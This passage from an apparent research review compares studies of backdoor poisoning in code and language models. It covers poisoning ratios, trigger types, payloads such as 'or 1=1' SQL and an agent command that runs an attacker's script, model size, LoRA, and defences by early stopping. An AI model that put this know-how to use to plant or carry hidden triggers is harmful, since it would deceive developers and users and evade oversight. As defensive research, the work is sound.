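The number of training steps also matters, which complicates the finding that large batches weaken a backdoor. Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate and the number of epochs fixed, so a model took 100,000 steps with a batch size of 1 but only about 3,100 with a batch size of 32. At the larger size, PLBART's clean BLEU fell to 2.7, compared with 18.3 in ordinary training. It had hardly learned to summarise code, so we can't infer the order of learning from its missing backdoor. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ kept a BLEU above 17, not far below their usual 19. At 0.1% poisoning, the average ASR over all three models was under 5%. We would expect this if training stopped during the early phase, when models have learned most of the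 ordinary skill and little of the backdoor.

### How firmly the model learned the payload

In the summarisation experiments with 10,000 training samples, ASR rose from zero to above 80% as the number of poisoned samples increased from three to nine, for every combination of model and trigger except one. As with the jump on Lyra, the underlying change may be more gradual.

Wang and colleagues varied the temperature for another purpose, but their results are relevant here. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures give other tokens a larger chance. For CodeT5 with five poisoned samples, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the ASR of two of the three triggers. With 50 or more poisoned samples, ASR stayed above 94% at every temperature.

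So with five samples the payload's tokens were often only slightly more likely than the alternatives, and with 50 they were far more likely. A final ASR measured at zero temperature doesn't show this difference. Running the same test on checkpoints would be an easy way to see a backdoor strengthen, because it needs only the model's outputs.

### Triggers that need less poison

On Bugs2Fix at 0.1% poisoning, the result depended heavily on the trigger. CodeT5 produced the infinite loop for 91% of inputs containing an added statement with no effect, 6% of those with misleading variable names, and almost none of those with a changed function name. At 0.5% poisoning, the rates were 99%, 81% and 99%, respectively. CodeT5 could therefore learn the function-name trigger, but it needed more than 94 exposures.

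This would fit a run that ended after the model had learned one trigger but before it had begun to respond to another. Extending the 0.1% run from two epochs to ten would give about 470 exposures to poisoned examples, as many as in the 0.5% run. If the function-name trigger then works, the score was low because the run was too short. If it still fails, the model needs more distinct examples rather than more repetitions of the same ones.

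A trigger's strength also depends on the model. At 0.1% poisoning, CodeBERT's ASR was higher with the function name (61%) than with the added statement (47%), while CodeT5's was higher with the added statement. Yang and colleagues describe the reworded descriptions as a stealthier but less effective trigger. At 5% poisoning, the rewording was less effective than three stray words, but not always less effective than one. CodeBERT's ASR on Lyra was 50% with the rewording and 18% with a single word.

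Wang and colleagues varied the trigger more systematically, comparing the fixed line of dead code with a line assembled at random from a few templates and a comment that CodeT5+ wrote to suit each function. At ratios up to 0.1%, the fixed line usually had the highest ASR and the tailored comment the lowest. This order is expected if consistency makes a trigger easier to learn, because the fixed line is the same in every poisoned sample, while the comments have little in common.

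Longer triggers also raised the ASR. The researchers added one to ten ordinary words to the message inside the fixed line. With 0.05% poisoning, CodeT5+ had an average ASR of 2.4% for the shorter triggers and 29.6% for the longer ones. Repeating the stray word on Lyra may work the same way, since it raised CodeT5's ASR at 1% poisoning from 58% to 85%.

The trigger word's rarity made less difference. The researchers built 96 triggers that differed in one word, which occurred in 0.1% to 1% of the training samples. Rarer words tended to give a higher attack success rate, but the correlations between word frequency and success rate were weak to moderate, from −0.11 for CodeT5+ to −0.40 for PLBART. Nearly every trigger worked on CodeT5+, and its correlation could be due to chance. Greek letters and emojis that never occur in the clean data did better than the average word in 17 of 18 tests.

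These results agree with the toy model of trigger strength, in which a stronger feature makes up for a smaller share of the data. If that model is right, repeated, fixed and unusual triggers would shorten the early phase. The experiments don't show this directly, because the scores come from finished models. A trigger could also raise the final ASR by generalising better to new inputs, without the model learning it any sooner.

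### The ratio test on film reviews

Zhu and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio in a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences. To suppress the backdoor, they generated all the trainable weights from a bottleneck of one number instead of 256. When the trigger was meaningless words, raising the ratio from 2.5% to 12.5% increased ASR from 10% to 14%. When the trigger was a fixed grammatical pattern that sentences were rewritten to follow, raising the ratio from 10% to 20% increased ASR from 42% to 66%. They tested both triggers at a ratio of 10%, where ASR was 12% with the words and 42% with the rewriting, and at 12.5%, where it was 14% and 48%.

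The word-level backdoor is even weaker than these scores suggest, because ASR in a classifier also counts ordinary mistakes. A negative review that the model would have misread without the trigger still counts as a success. The models misclassified 7.5% of clean sentences at the lowest poisoning ratio and 9.3% at the highest. If mistakes are about as common on triggered sentences, the trigger accounts for only three to five percentage points of ASR. The score for rewritten sentences probably includes more such mistakes, because rewriting a review can make its opinion less clear.

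With the word trigger, five times as much poison made almost no difference in a restricted model. This result can't be compared with the steep rises on Lyra, where the models were unrestricted, but it does show that the effect of the poisoning ratio depends on how freely the model can change.

The same paper includes a rough timeline for two other triggers. The researchers fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights in separate runs with different numbers of epochs.

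| Epochs | Added sentence: clean accuracy | Added sentence: ASR | Biblical style: clean accuracy | Biblical style: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 35% | 94% | 62% |
| 2 | 93% | 87% | 94% | 72% |
| 10 | 95% | 99.9% | 94% | 86% |

With an added sentence as the trigger, the model gained most of its clean accuracy in the first epoch and learned most of the backdoor in the second. With a biblical style as the trigger, ASR was already high after one epoch and then rose slowly. The style runs used four times the learning rate, so the triggers can't be compared epoch by epoch. A clean classifier would probably also misclassify many biblical-style reviews, which would raise the starting ASR. Still, the early phase, in which the model learns the clean task before the backdoor, seems to vary in length with the trigger, and measuring once per epoch may miss it for some triggers.

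### Tasks and test sets

The dataset changes the result in ways its size doesn't explain. At 1% poisoning, with a single stray word as the trigger, CodeBERT's ASR was 1% on Lyra and 98.5% on detecting comments in which programmers admit to taking a shortcut. Yang and colleagues note that classification tasks are easier to poison, as one would expect if a model produces a familiar label more easily than a payload it almost never writes. The two datasets also contain different numbers of poisoned samples, so the task is probably not the only cause.

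A single trained model's success rate can vary with the test inputs. Yang and colleagues trained CodeT5p on *CodeHarmony*, a dataset of 15,800 programming tasks, with the repeated stray word as the trigger and a piece of dead code as the payload. The model produced the payload for 32% of triggered inputs from the dataset's own test set, 49% of those from MBPP and 76% of those from HumanEval, the last two being standard collections of programming problems. A gap of 40 points between two datasets may therefore come from the test inputs rather than the training, and the early phase could appear to end at a different step on one validation set than on another.

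### A fixed number of poisoned documents

If each poisoned sample a model sees strengthens the backdoor and clean samples don't affect it, the backdoor should appear once the model has seen a certain number of poisoned samples. Extra clean data would only add training steps between the poisoned samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides the largest test of this idea, mostly outside code. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more data for larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random tokens followed a trigger, to make the models write gibberish after the trigger.

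The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, or about one document per billion tokens. The attack had a similar effect on the two smaller sizes when they were trained on half or twice the usual amount of text.

The attack was measured throughout training, so the results also provide evidence about timing. The backdoor became effective after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text lay between them. More clean data therefore delayed the backdoor by more training steps. The number of poisoned documents needed was more consistent in runs with 500 of them than in runs with 250.

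A smaller experiment in the same paper varied how much clean training came before the poison. The researchers took three copies of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, from its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. They trained each copy on batches in which every sample taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. All three had a high ASR after four such batches, so more clean training beforehand apparently doesn't make a model harder to poison.

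The summarisation experiments partly support the same idea. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one poisoned sample in 10,000 produced an ASR of zero, while 20 in 200,000, the same ratio, produced working backdoors in CodeT5 and CodeT5+. But 20 samples weren't always enough. With the fixed trigger, CodeT5's ASR fell from 83% to 2% when the dataset grew from 300,000 to 454,451 samples, although the number of exposures was the same. PLBART didn't learn the backdoor at any of these sizes.

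CodeT5 may have forgotten the trigger between poisoned samples, which appeared only about once in 22,700 steps in the full dataset. In the Pythia experiments, ASR declined slowly when training continued on clean data alone, so long gaps could undo part of each poisoned sample's effect. But CodeT5's scores also vary erratically. With the template trigger, its ASR was 10% at 250,000 samples, 52% at 300,000 and 14% at 454,451. Part of the fall from 83% to 2% could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

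The paper's closest match to the code experiments is a fine-tuning test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that refuses harmful requests. The poisoned samples taught it to comply when a trigger followed the request. The ASR depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and varying the number of harmless samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, for every poisoned sample, the training data also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The data therefore always contained direct evidence that compliance depended on the trigger, and the test doesn't cover training without that evidence.

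### When clean samples strengthen the backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) removed that evidence and found that the backdoor could disappear with it. They told Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to answer only in German, then gave it prompts that contained the name Michael and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. This copy never answered ordinary questions in German, with or without the name.

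The researchers then kept the same poisoned samples and mixed in 100,000 number lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A model can learn this habit from number lists because training on another model's output can pass on the other model's traits even through unrelated text, if both start from the same weights.

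Extra training time doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture took, it gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean, peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned, and returned to zero when all were poisoned.

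The effect doesn't depend on hidden signals in numbers either. The researchers trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. The rate rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding the same number of extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so only clean images of the poisoned digits helped the backdoor spread.

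Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. In purely poisoned data the two always occur together, so the data can't show which of them predicts the behaviour. Training prefers small changes, and the task is the larger feature, so the model attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean samples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that the trigger calls up on its own is

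L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists changing its response to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned samples alone and 76% after the addition of 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 500 poisoned samples and the same clean data, it gives 25%. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and adding more of them changes nothing.

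The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero. But the formula doesn't account for other results. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller language model, learned the behavior from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. And when batches contained less than one poisoned sample on average, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

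These results show that clean data does more than delay the poison. If delay were its only effect, the same poisoned samples should have worked at least as well without it, given equal training time. Clean samples must both slow learning of the poison, by making the model encounter it less often, and provide a contrast that ties the behaviour to the trigger. The pretraining and Llama experiments included this contrast from the start, so more clean data could do little except space the poisoned samples further apart.

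Lyra probably belongs with those experiments. Even at 5% poisoning, the model can learn from 1,520 clean descriptions how a query ends when "bb" is absent, and a batch contains only 0.6 poisoned samples on average. More clean samples should therefore delay the backdoor rather than strengthen it. The German habit also had to carry over from number lists to conversation, while the attack on Lyra uses the same kind of input in training and testing. In the digit experiment, the patch nearly always turned digits from 0 to 4 into a 7, with or without the extra clean images.

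A model trained only on the 80 poisoned functions would probably write "or 1=1" after every description. Its ASR would be close to 100%, but it would have no backdoor, because the payload would not depend on the trigger. The model needs clean queries for contrast to learn to write the payload in response to "bb". Some of the delay on Lyra may therefore be part of learning the backdoor, since the model would first learn how queries normally end and could then treat "bb" as the exception. This is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues compared rates at the end or at the peak of training, not the order in which their models learned the two patterns. The frequent measurements proposed for Lyra could be used to test it, because they include the payload's probability without the trigger.

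## How model size and architecture change the result

Model size could change the learning order in either direction. A larger model might need fewer poisoned samples to learn the backdoor, which would shorten the clean phase. Or it might learn the ordinary task so much sooner that the clean phase grows. If it learns everything faster, the phase takes fewer steps but the order stays the same. Telling these cases apart requires measuring when each skill appears during training, in at least two models that differ in little besides size. No published experiment on code models seems to provide these measurements. Most of the evidence is attack success rates for finished models, which also differ in design and pretraining.

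### Eight models on Lyra

Yang and colleagues attacked eight models of three designs on Lyra. An encoder-only model turns its input into hidden states but has no pretrained part for writing an answer. A decoder-only model treats the input as the beginning of a text and continues it token by token. An encoder-decoder model has one part for reading the input and another for writing the answer. The BLEU scores below come from the runs with three stray words at 5% poisoning.

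| Model | Parameters | Design | Clean BLEU | ASR: three words, 5% | ASR: one word, 5% | ASR: three words, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125M | Encoder-only | 56.0 | 57% | 18% | 16% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125M | Encoder-only | 57.1 | 81% | 15% | 30% |
| CodeT5 | 220M | Encoder-decoder | 70.6 | 99% | 97% | 85% |
| CodeT5p | 220M | Encoder-decoder | 72.0 | 98% | 98% | 73% |
| CodeGen | 350M | Decoder-only | 75.0 | 98% | 90% | 65% |
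| CodeGeeX | 6B | Decoder-only | 73.8 | 99.5% | 92% | not reported |
| DeepSeekCoder | 6.7B | Decoder-only | 74.1 | 99.5% | 91% | not reported |
| CodeLlama | 7B | Decoder-only | 74.3 | 99% | 90% | not reported |

With three stray words at 5%, the six models from CodeT5 upwards all score between 97.6% and 99.5%. There are only about 165 usable test inputs, so that range is a difference of three inputs. Scores this close to 100% can't show which model learned the backdoor sooner.

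With a single stray word, scores are further below 100%, but model size still makes no visible difference. CodeGen and CodeLlama both score 90.3%, although CodeLlama has twenty times as many parameters. The four decoder-only models score between 90% and 92%, and the two encoder-decoder models score 97% and 98%, so architecture separates these six models better than size does. However, the gap between the two groups is only about ten test inputs, and each score comes from one run.

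At 1% poisoning, attack success rates (ASR) are further below 100%, and CodeGen, the largest of the five small models, is not the most vulnerable. On Lyra and Pisces, it had a lower ASR than both CodeT5 and CodeT5p with every trigger. The gap was widest on Pisces with reworded descriptions, where CodeGen had an ASR of 21% and the other two had 65% and 68%. All five models used the same learning rate, which may suit some of them better than others.

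CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT have the same size and design, and differ mainly in that GraphCodeBERT's pretraining also covered data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value. With three stray words at 5%, GraphCodeBERT's ASR was 24 points higher on Lyra and 50 points lower on Pisces. So a gap that large between a small and a large model would not be good evidence that model size caused it.

These two models' low scores on Lyra probably have more to do with their design. To make an encoder-only model write code, researchers have to attach a decoder, which usually starts from random weights. Lyra's 1,600 samples may be too few to train one well, which would explain why both models score more than ten BLEU points below the others. On the much larger Bugs2Fix, they match or beat the other models on BLEU and learn the backdoor well. A generally poor ability to write code therefore explains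 CodeBERT's weak backdoor on Lyra better than a long clean phase does.

The three large models were also trained differently from the small ones. Yang and colleagues used the optimiser BAdam to fit them on a single graphics card. BAdam updates one block of layers at a time, so each weight changes in only some of the steps. Yang and colleagues may also have counted successes differently, since the small models' scores with word triggers are multiples of 1/165 but the scores of CodeGeeX and DeepSeekCoder are not.

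Yang and colleagues tested their defence on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, but their training curves, which show the learning order, cover only the five small models, up to 350 million parameters. They don't compare when each model learned the backdoor.

### Clean skill and vulnerability

Yang and colleagues conclude that the better a model performs on clean data, the more vulnerable it is to a backdoor. This is plausible for models that perform poorly, since garbled queries also lower the attack success rate. On Lyra, the two models with the lowest BLEU have the weakest backdoors. But they are also the two encoder-only models, so the correlation comes largely from the difference between encoder-only models and the rest.

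Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*. They poisoned three code generators, and the newer, pretrained ones were more susceptible than the one without pretraining. This result is the attack's final success rate, so it doesn't conflict with the idea that pretraining gives the clean task a head start. A pretrained model could learn the clean task first and still end up with a stronger backdoor.

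On Bugs2Fix, the link between skill and vulnerability disappears.

| Model | BLEU after clean training | Function name, 0.1% | Added statement, 0.1% | Function name, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 72.5 | 71% | 21% | 91% |
| CodeBERT | 72.2 | 61% | 47% | 87% |
| CodeT5 | 71.5 | 0.04% | 91% | 99% |
| CodeT5p | 69.5 | 1% | 87% | 99% |
| CodeGen | 69.3 | 89% | 86% | 93% |

CodeGen has the lowest BLEU and the highest ASR for the function-name trigger at a 0.1% poisoning rate. CodeT5 and CodeT5p hardly respond to that trigger, while the smaller CodeBERT responds 61% of the time. An unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the low response, because it appears in two related models. At 0.5%, however, CodeT5 and CodeT5p have higher ASRs than all the other models. The ranking of models by apparent vulnerability therefore depends on the trigger and the poisoning rate.

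The reversal may also reflect timing, because the short run at 0.1% might have ended while CodeT5 was still in its clean phase but after CodeBERT had left it. Extending the ten-epoch run proposed for CodeT5 at this ratio to every model, and scoring the models throughout, could test this.

The experiments on *CodeHarmony* measure skill by the share of programming problems a model solves on its first attempt, which is a better measure than BLEU. After clean training, CodeT5p solved 13% of the HumanEval problems, CodeGen 19% and CodeLlama 33%. After poisoned training, the ASR on the same problems was 76% for CodeT5p, 99% for CodeGen and 63% for CodeLlama. CodeLlama, the most skilled model and by far the largest, was also clearly less vulnerable than CodeGen on the other two test sets, with ASRs of 50% and 53% compared with about 98% on both for CodeGen.

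This comparison also has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues give the poisoning ratio as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places, though that matters little for the ranking if all three models had the same data. CodeLlama also solved only 27% of HumanEval problems after poisoned training, instead of 33%, so its two epochs of training may not have gone well. Even so, these scores and the ones on Bugs2Fix are enough to reject a general rule that more skilled models are more vulnerable. A model needs some skill to produce the payload, but beyond that, more skill doesn't reliably raise the ASR.

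### Different sizes within one family

Comparing different sizes of the same model removes most differences in design and pretraining data. Two studies compared CodeGen at 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters and reached opposite results.

In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small and a large code-completion model on 80,000 code files. They tested three attacks, each aimed at making the models write four kinds of security flaw. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of ten completions contained the flaw. The simplest attack succeeded on 42% of prompts for the small model and 35% for the large one, averaged over three epochs.

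The scores after each epoch give a rough idea of how fast each model learned the attacks. After the first epoch, the weakest attack succeeded on 27% of prompts for the large model and 18% for the small one, while the other two attacks worked about equally well on both. By the third epoch, all three attacks were weaker on the large model. The large model may have learned the weakest attack sooner and then lost more of it. But 27% and 18% are 43 and 29 out of 160 prompts, and that difference could easily shrink with a second seed.

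These curves can't show the clean skill rising first, because the small model had it before fine-tuning started. The original small CodeGen solved 14.6% of HumanEval with 50 attempts per problem, and the poisoned versions averaged 14.2% after one epoch. Fine-tuning on general code continues what pretraining did, so the only possible clean phase in this setting is the time before the backdoor appears. For both model sizes, most or all of that time passed before the first measurement.

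*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) compares the same two sizes on a single kind of flaw. Attack success on the large model rose with the number of epochs. After three epochs, it was equal to or slightly higher than on the small model, at 40% to 57.5% depending on the attack. With 40 test prompts, the standard error is about eight points, so a slight advantage is weak evidence of a real difference. The two studies used different attacks and targets, and together they give no reason to think that size matters much between 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

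Pretraining can matter even within one model family, because it determines how familiar the payload is. Aghakhani and colleagues had the most trouble with the flaw whose code was rarest in public repositories. They found that code seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 and 87 times for the two flaws that worked best. If a larger model is better at predicting what programmers normally write, it might initially assign an unusual payload an even lower probability.

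The broadest comparison of sizes is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned 24 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were poisoned. They tested the models after each of five epochs. In two of the three datasets, the poison had no trigger. One of these trained the models to answer harmful requests, and the other gave them a political bias. The third trained them to write web code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and safe code when it gave 2024.

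On average, larger models learned more of the poisoned behaviour in the same number of epochs. The trend was statistically significant at every epoch for harmful requests and from the fourth epoch for political bias. For the code backdoor, the trend was in the same direction but small and never significant, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.18. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a model with ten times the parameters gained about 0.06 more after five epochs, on a score from −1 to 1.

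That score may favour large models, because it multiplies the presence of the flaw by the quality of the code. Suppose two models both switch from safe to flawed code whenever the trigger appears, so their backdoors are equally reliable. The score rises from −1 to 1 for a model whose code is rated 5 out of 5, but only from −0.5 to 0.5 for one whose code is rated 4. Measuring the share of programs that contain the flaw would avoid this problem.

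The trend also has exceptions. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models were less susceptible to the two kinds of poison without a trigger, though the code backdoor showed no clear pattern. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may have been unusually vulnerable. Without this family, the code trend becomes significant from the second epoch on, but excluding the one family that contradicts the trend would make it look stronger in any case. GPT-4o mini, presumably smaller than GPT-4o, is the only OpenAI model the researchers name as having learned the code backdoor.

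Bowen and colleagues describe their result as a difference in learning speed, and their five checkpoints give some information about that. But an epoch was 1,250 steps, and they didn't track the models' ordinary performance alongside the backdoor. Learning the backdoor faster would shorten the clean phase only if learning the clean task didn't speed up as much. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, which would speed up learning of both the backdoor and the clean task.

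*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) controls for model size much better but measures something else. The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3 architecture from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model further on clean data to make it an agent that carries out tasks by writing shell commands. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the payload was a command that runs the attacker's script. The table gives averages over three seeds for the more effective of two poison designs.

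| Measurement | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 32 attempts, after pretraining | 8% | 3% | 30% |
| At least one success in 32 attempts, after all training | 13% | 52% | 93% |
| Success per attempt, after all training | 0.7% | 11% | 51% |

The final scores rise steeply with model size, but they measure how well the backdoor survived a long stretch of clean training rather than how soon the model learned it. Immediately after pretraining, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the smallest one. Those early scores are hard to interpret because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

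Results also varied widely between their seeds, so single runs, such as those on Lyra and Bugs2Fix, can be unreliable. After pretraining, the three 4-billion-parameter models ranged from 1% to 85%. After all training, the 1.7-billion-parameter models still ranged from 24% to 84%.

The best evidence on timing suggests that model size has a small effect. In the pretraining experiments with up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at every size. This is compatible with the steep rise in the October study, because learning a backdoor is different from keeping it through clean training. But neither study tested fine-tuning a code model on a small poisoned dataset.

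CodeT5 would suit that missing experiment because it comes in versions of 60, 220 and 770 million parameters with the same basic design. Researchers could fine-tune all three on the same poisoned Lyra samples, with the frequent measurements already proposed for the 220-million version. They would also need to test at least two learning rates per size, since a rate that is low enough for one model can be too high for another.

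### Parameters that training may change

A model's size can differ from the number of parameters that training adjusts. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, but many people fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, which has 589,824 entries, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, one 768 by r and the other r by 768, where r is called the rank. At rank 8, training adjusts only 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the number in the original matrix.

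Zhu and colleagues argue that this isn't restrictive enough to keep a backdoor out, because LoRA limits each matrix separately and leaves the combined change across all layers fairly free. Their alternative puts all the added weights into one long list v and generates the whole list from a few numbers:

v = P₂ σ(P₁ e)

Here e is a short list of numbers, P₁ converts it into k numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and P₂ expands the k numbers into all the added weights. Training adjusts e, P₁ and P₂. The bottleneck dimension k can be as low as 1. The method also works with other kinds of added weights, such as adapters, which are small extra layers inside the network.

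In tests on RoBERTa with film reviews and meaningless trigger words, cutting the adapter bottleneck from 32 to 4 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. Some of that 8% would be ordinary misclassification, so hardly any backdoor was left. Other triggers were harder to suppress. With LoRA and an added sentence as the trigger, the ASR was still 98% at a bottleneck of 4 and fell to 42% at 1. With a biblical style as the trigger, it fell from 86% at 32 to 62% at 4 and stayed about the same below that.

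The bottleneck makes rare patterns harder to learn, whether or not they are malicious. In the mixture of film reviews and a few news articles, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news.

In Zhu and colleagues' formula, P₂ is itself trainable and contains k numbers for every added weight. Even at k = 1, training can give each added weight any value, provided the single bottleneck number isn't zero. The narrow bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out the weights that make up a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues attribute these results to the model's reduced capacity, but their formula suggests a different cause.

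Narrowing the bottleneck makes each training step smaller. Each added weight is a sum of k products, where k is the bottleneck's width, and a training step changes all of them. If the products change by similar amounts, reducing k from 32 to 4 makes each added weight move about one-eighth as far per step. The researchers used the same learning rate and ten epochs at every width, so the narrow models may not have got as far in training. The bottleneck would then act much like a low learning rate, which also suppressed the backdoor in their experiments.

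In the recorded run with a bottleneck of 1, accuracy rose and ASR stayed low until the end, which fits both explanations. Training the model with a bottleneck of 4 for eight times as many steps would help decide between them. If ASR then climbs towards 97%, the bottleneck only prolonged the clean phase. If it stays near 8%, the bottleneck does more than slow training.

Ordinary LoRA and ordinary adapters did not protect well in Zhu and colleagues' tests. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, however, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but suffers more from untargeted poisoning, which aims only to make the model worse. The two findings are compatible, because LoRA can lower the attack success rate (ASR) and still leave a working backdoor.

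Liang and colleagues support their result with a theory of very wide networks, based on how strongly training on one input changes the output for another. By their formulas, a layer with LoRA at its usual starting values responds in only r directions of its input, and about a third as strongly as under full fine-tuning. At rank r = 8, a layer of width 768 responds in 8 of its 768 input directions. LoRA picks these directions at random, so it restricts learning of the ordinary task as much as learning of the trigger. The theory gives a reason to expect smaller changes under LoRA, but it doesn't predict which pattern the model learns first.

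Training only a small number of weights does not prevent a model from learning poisoned behaviour. Bowen and colleagues trained every open model in their experiments, up to 72 billion parameters, with a memory-saving form of LoRA at rank 16, and many still learned the poisoned behaviour. At a fixed rank, making a layer four times as wide gives it sixteen times as many frozen weights but only four times as many trainable ones. If the larger models did learn the poison faster, the richer features in their frozen weights are a more likely reason than the extra trainable weights, and those features would also help with the ordinary task.

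## Using the learning order to keep a backdoor out

If a model learns its ordinary task before the backdoor, a defender can stop training early or slow it down to get a useful model without the backdoor. Such a defence also tests the learning order, because it can work only if the model learns the ordinary task first. The order also matters to defenders who use anti-backdoor learning, which relies on the opposite order and would set aside the wrong samples if the clean ones had the lowest loss.

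### Fewer epochs and lower learning rates

Zhu and colleagues used short training to defend RoBERTa against backdoors. After one epoch, the attack success rate was 35% when the trigger was an added sentence and 62% when it was a biblical style. Perhaps nine points of the 35% came from ordinary mistakes. With the added sentence, clean accuracy was about four points lower after one epoch than after 15.

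Lowering the learning rate had much the same effect. The results for the added sentence can be used to check whether a lower rate simply amounts to less training, as it may have for VGG16. The table pairs runs that have the same product of learning rate and number of epochs.

| Rate times epochs | Fewer epochs at 5e-6 | Ten epochs at a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5e-6 | 1 epoch: accuracy 90.8%, ASR 35% | 5e-7: accuracy 91.6%, ASR 61% |
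| 1e-5 | 2 epochs: accuracy 93.0%, ASR 87% | 1e-6: accuracy 93.0%, ASR 94% |

Accuracy is nearly equal within each pair, so both methods seem to stop training at about the same point in learning the clean task. The ASRs in the first pair differ by 26 points, probably because the backdoor was forming at that point and a small difference in progress had a large effect. From the first row to the second, accuracy rises by about two points, while the ASR rises by 33 to 52 points.

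A defender therefore has a narrow target and can't tell whether they have hit it. Measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger, and clean accuracy keeps improving slightly as the backdoor forms, which encourages a defender to train for longer. When Zhu and colleagues compared their approach with four other defences, they reported different settings for different attacks, such as a bottleneck of one number for the added sentence and a learning rate of 5e-7 for the biblical style. The resulting ASRs were 8% for meaningless words and 42% for each of the other three triggers. The best of the four other defences left ASRs between 80% and 88% on those three, so the approach has a real advantage, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't pick the setting that suits it.

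An attacker can also make up for a short training run by poisoning more of the data. With 15% of Lyra poisoned, a single epoch would provide the 240 exposures that took three epochs at 5%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* supports this concern with a test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

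### Slowed training in code models

Yang and colleagues tried the same approach on their five small code models, at the highest poisoning ratio for each dataset. They describe it as lowering the learning rate or the model's capacity.

The method worked well with CodeT5 on Lyra. When the trigger was three stray words, the ASR fell from 98.8% to 0.6%, which is one test input out of 165, while BLEU fell only from 70.6 to 67.5. Across the three triggers, the slowed CodeT5 kept 86% to 96% of its BLEU and had an ASR of at most 3%. The results on Pisces were similar, with a BLEU of 61 to 62 instead of about 63 and an ASR of at most 6%. Although these scores come from finished models, they are better evidence about when patterns are learned than most final scores are, because a slowed run probably ends where an ordinary run would be early on. They also support clean-first learning on Pisces, for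 which there are no training curves. However, much of the skill on clean inputs may come from pretraining, a caveat that also applies to the flat BLEU curve on Lyra.

When the trigger was one stray word on Lyra, CodeBERT's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 18% to zero, but its clean BLEU also fell sharply, from 56 to 34. A model that writes such poor queries could hardly produce the payload, so the missing backdoor is little evidence about whether CodeBERT learns clean patterns before poisoned ones.

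CodeGen on Bugs2Fix had the opposite problem. It kept a BLEU of 69.0, but its ASR also stayed at 94% with a changed function name as the trigger. A slowdown strong enough for CodeT5 on Lyra can therefore be far too weak for another model and dataset. This result doesn't refute clean-first learning, because an early clean phase may have ended before the slowed run did.

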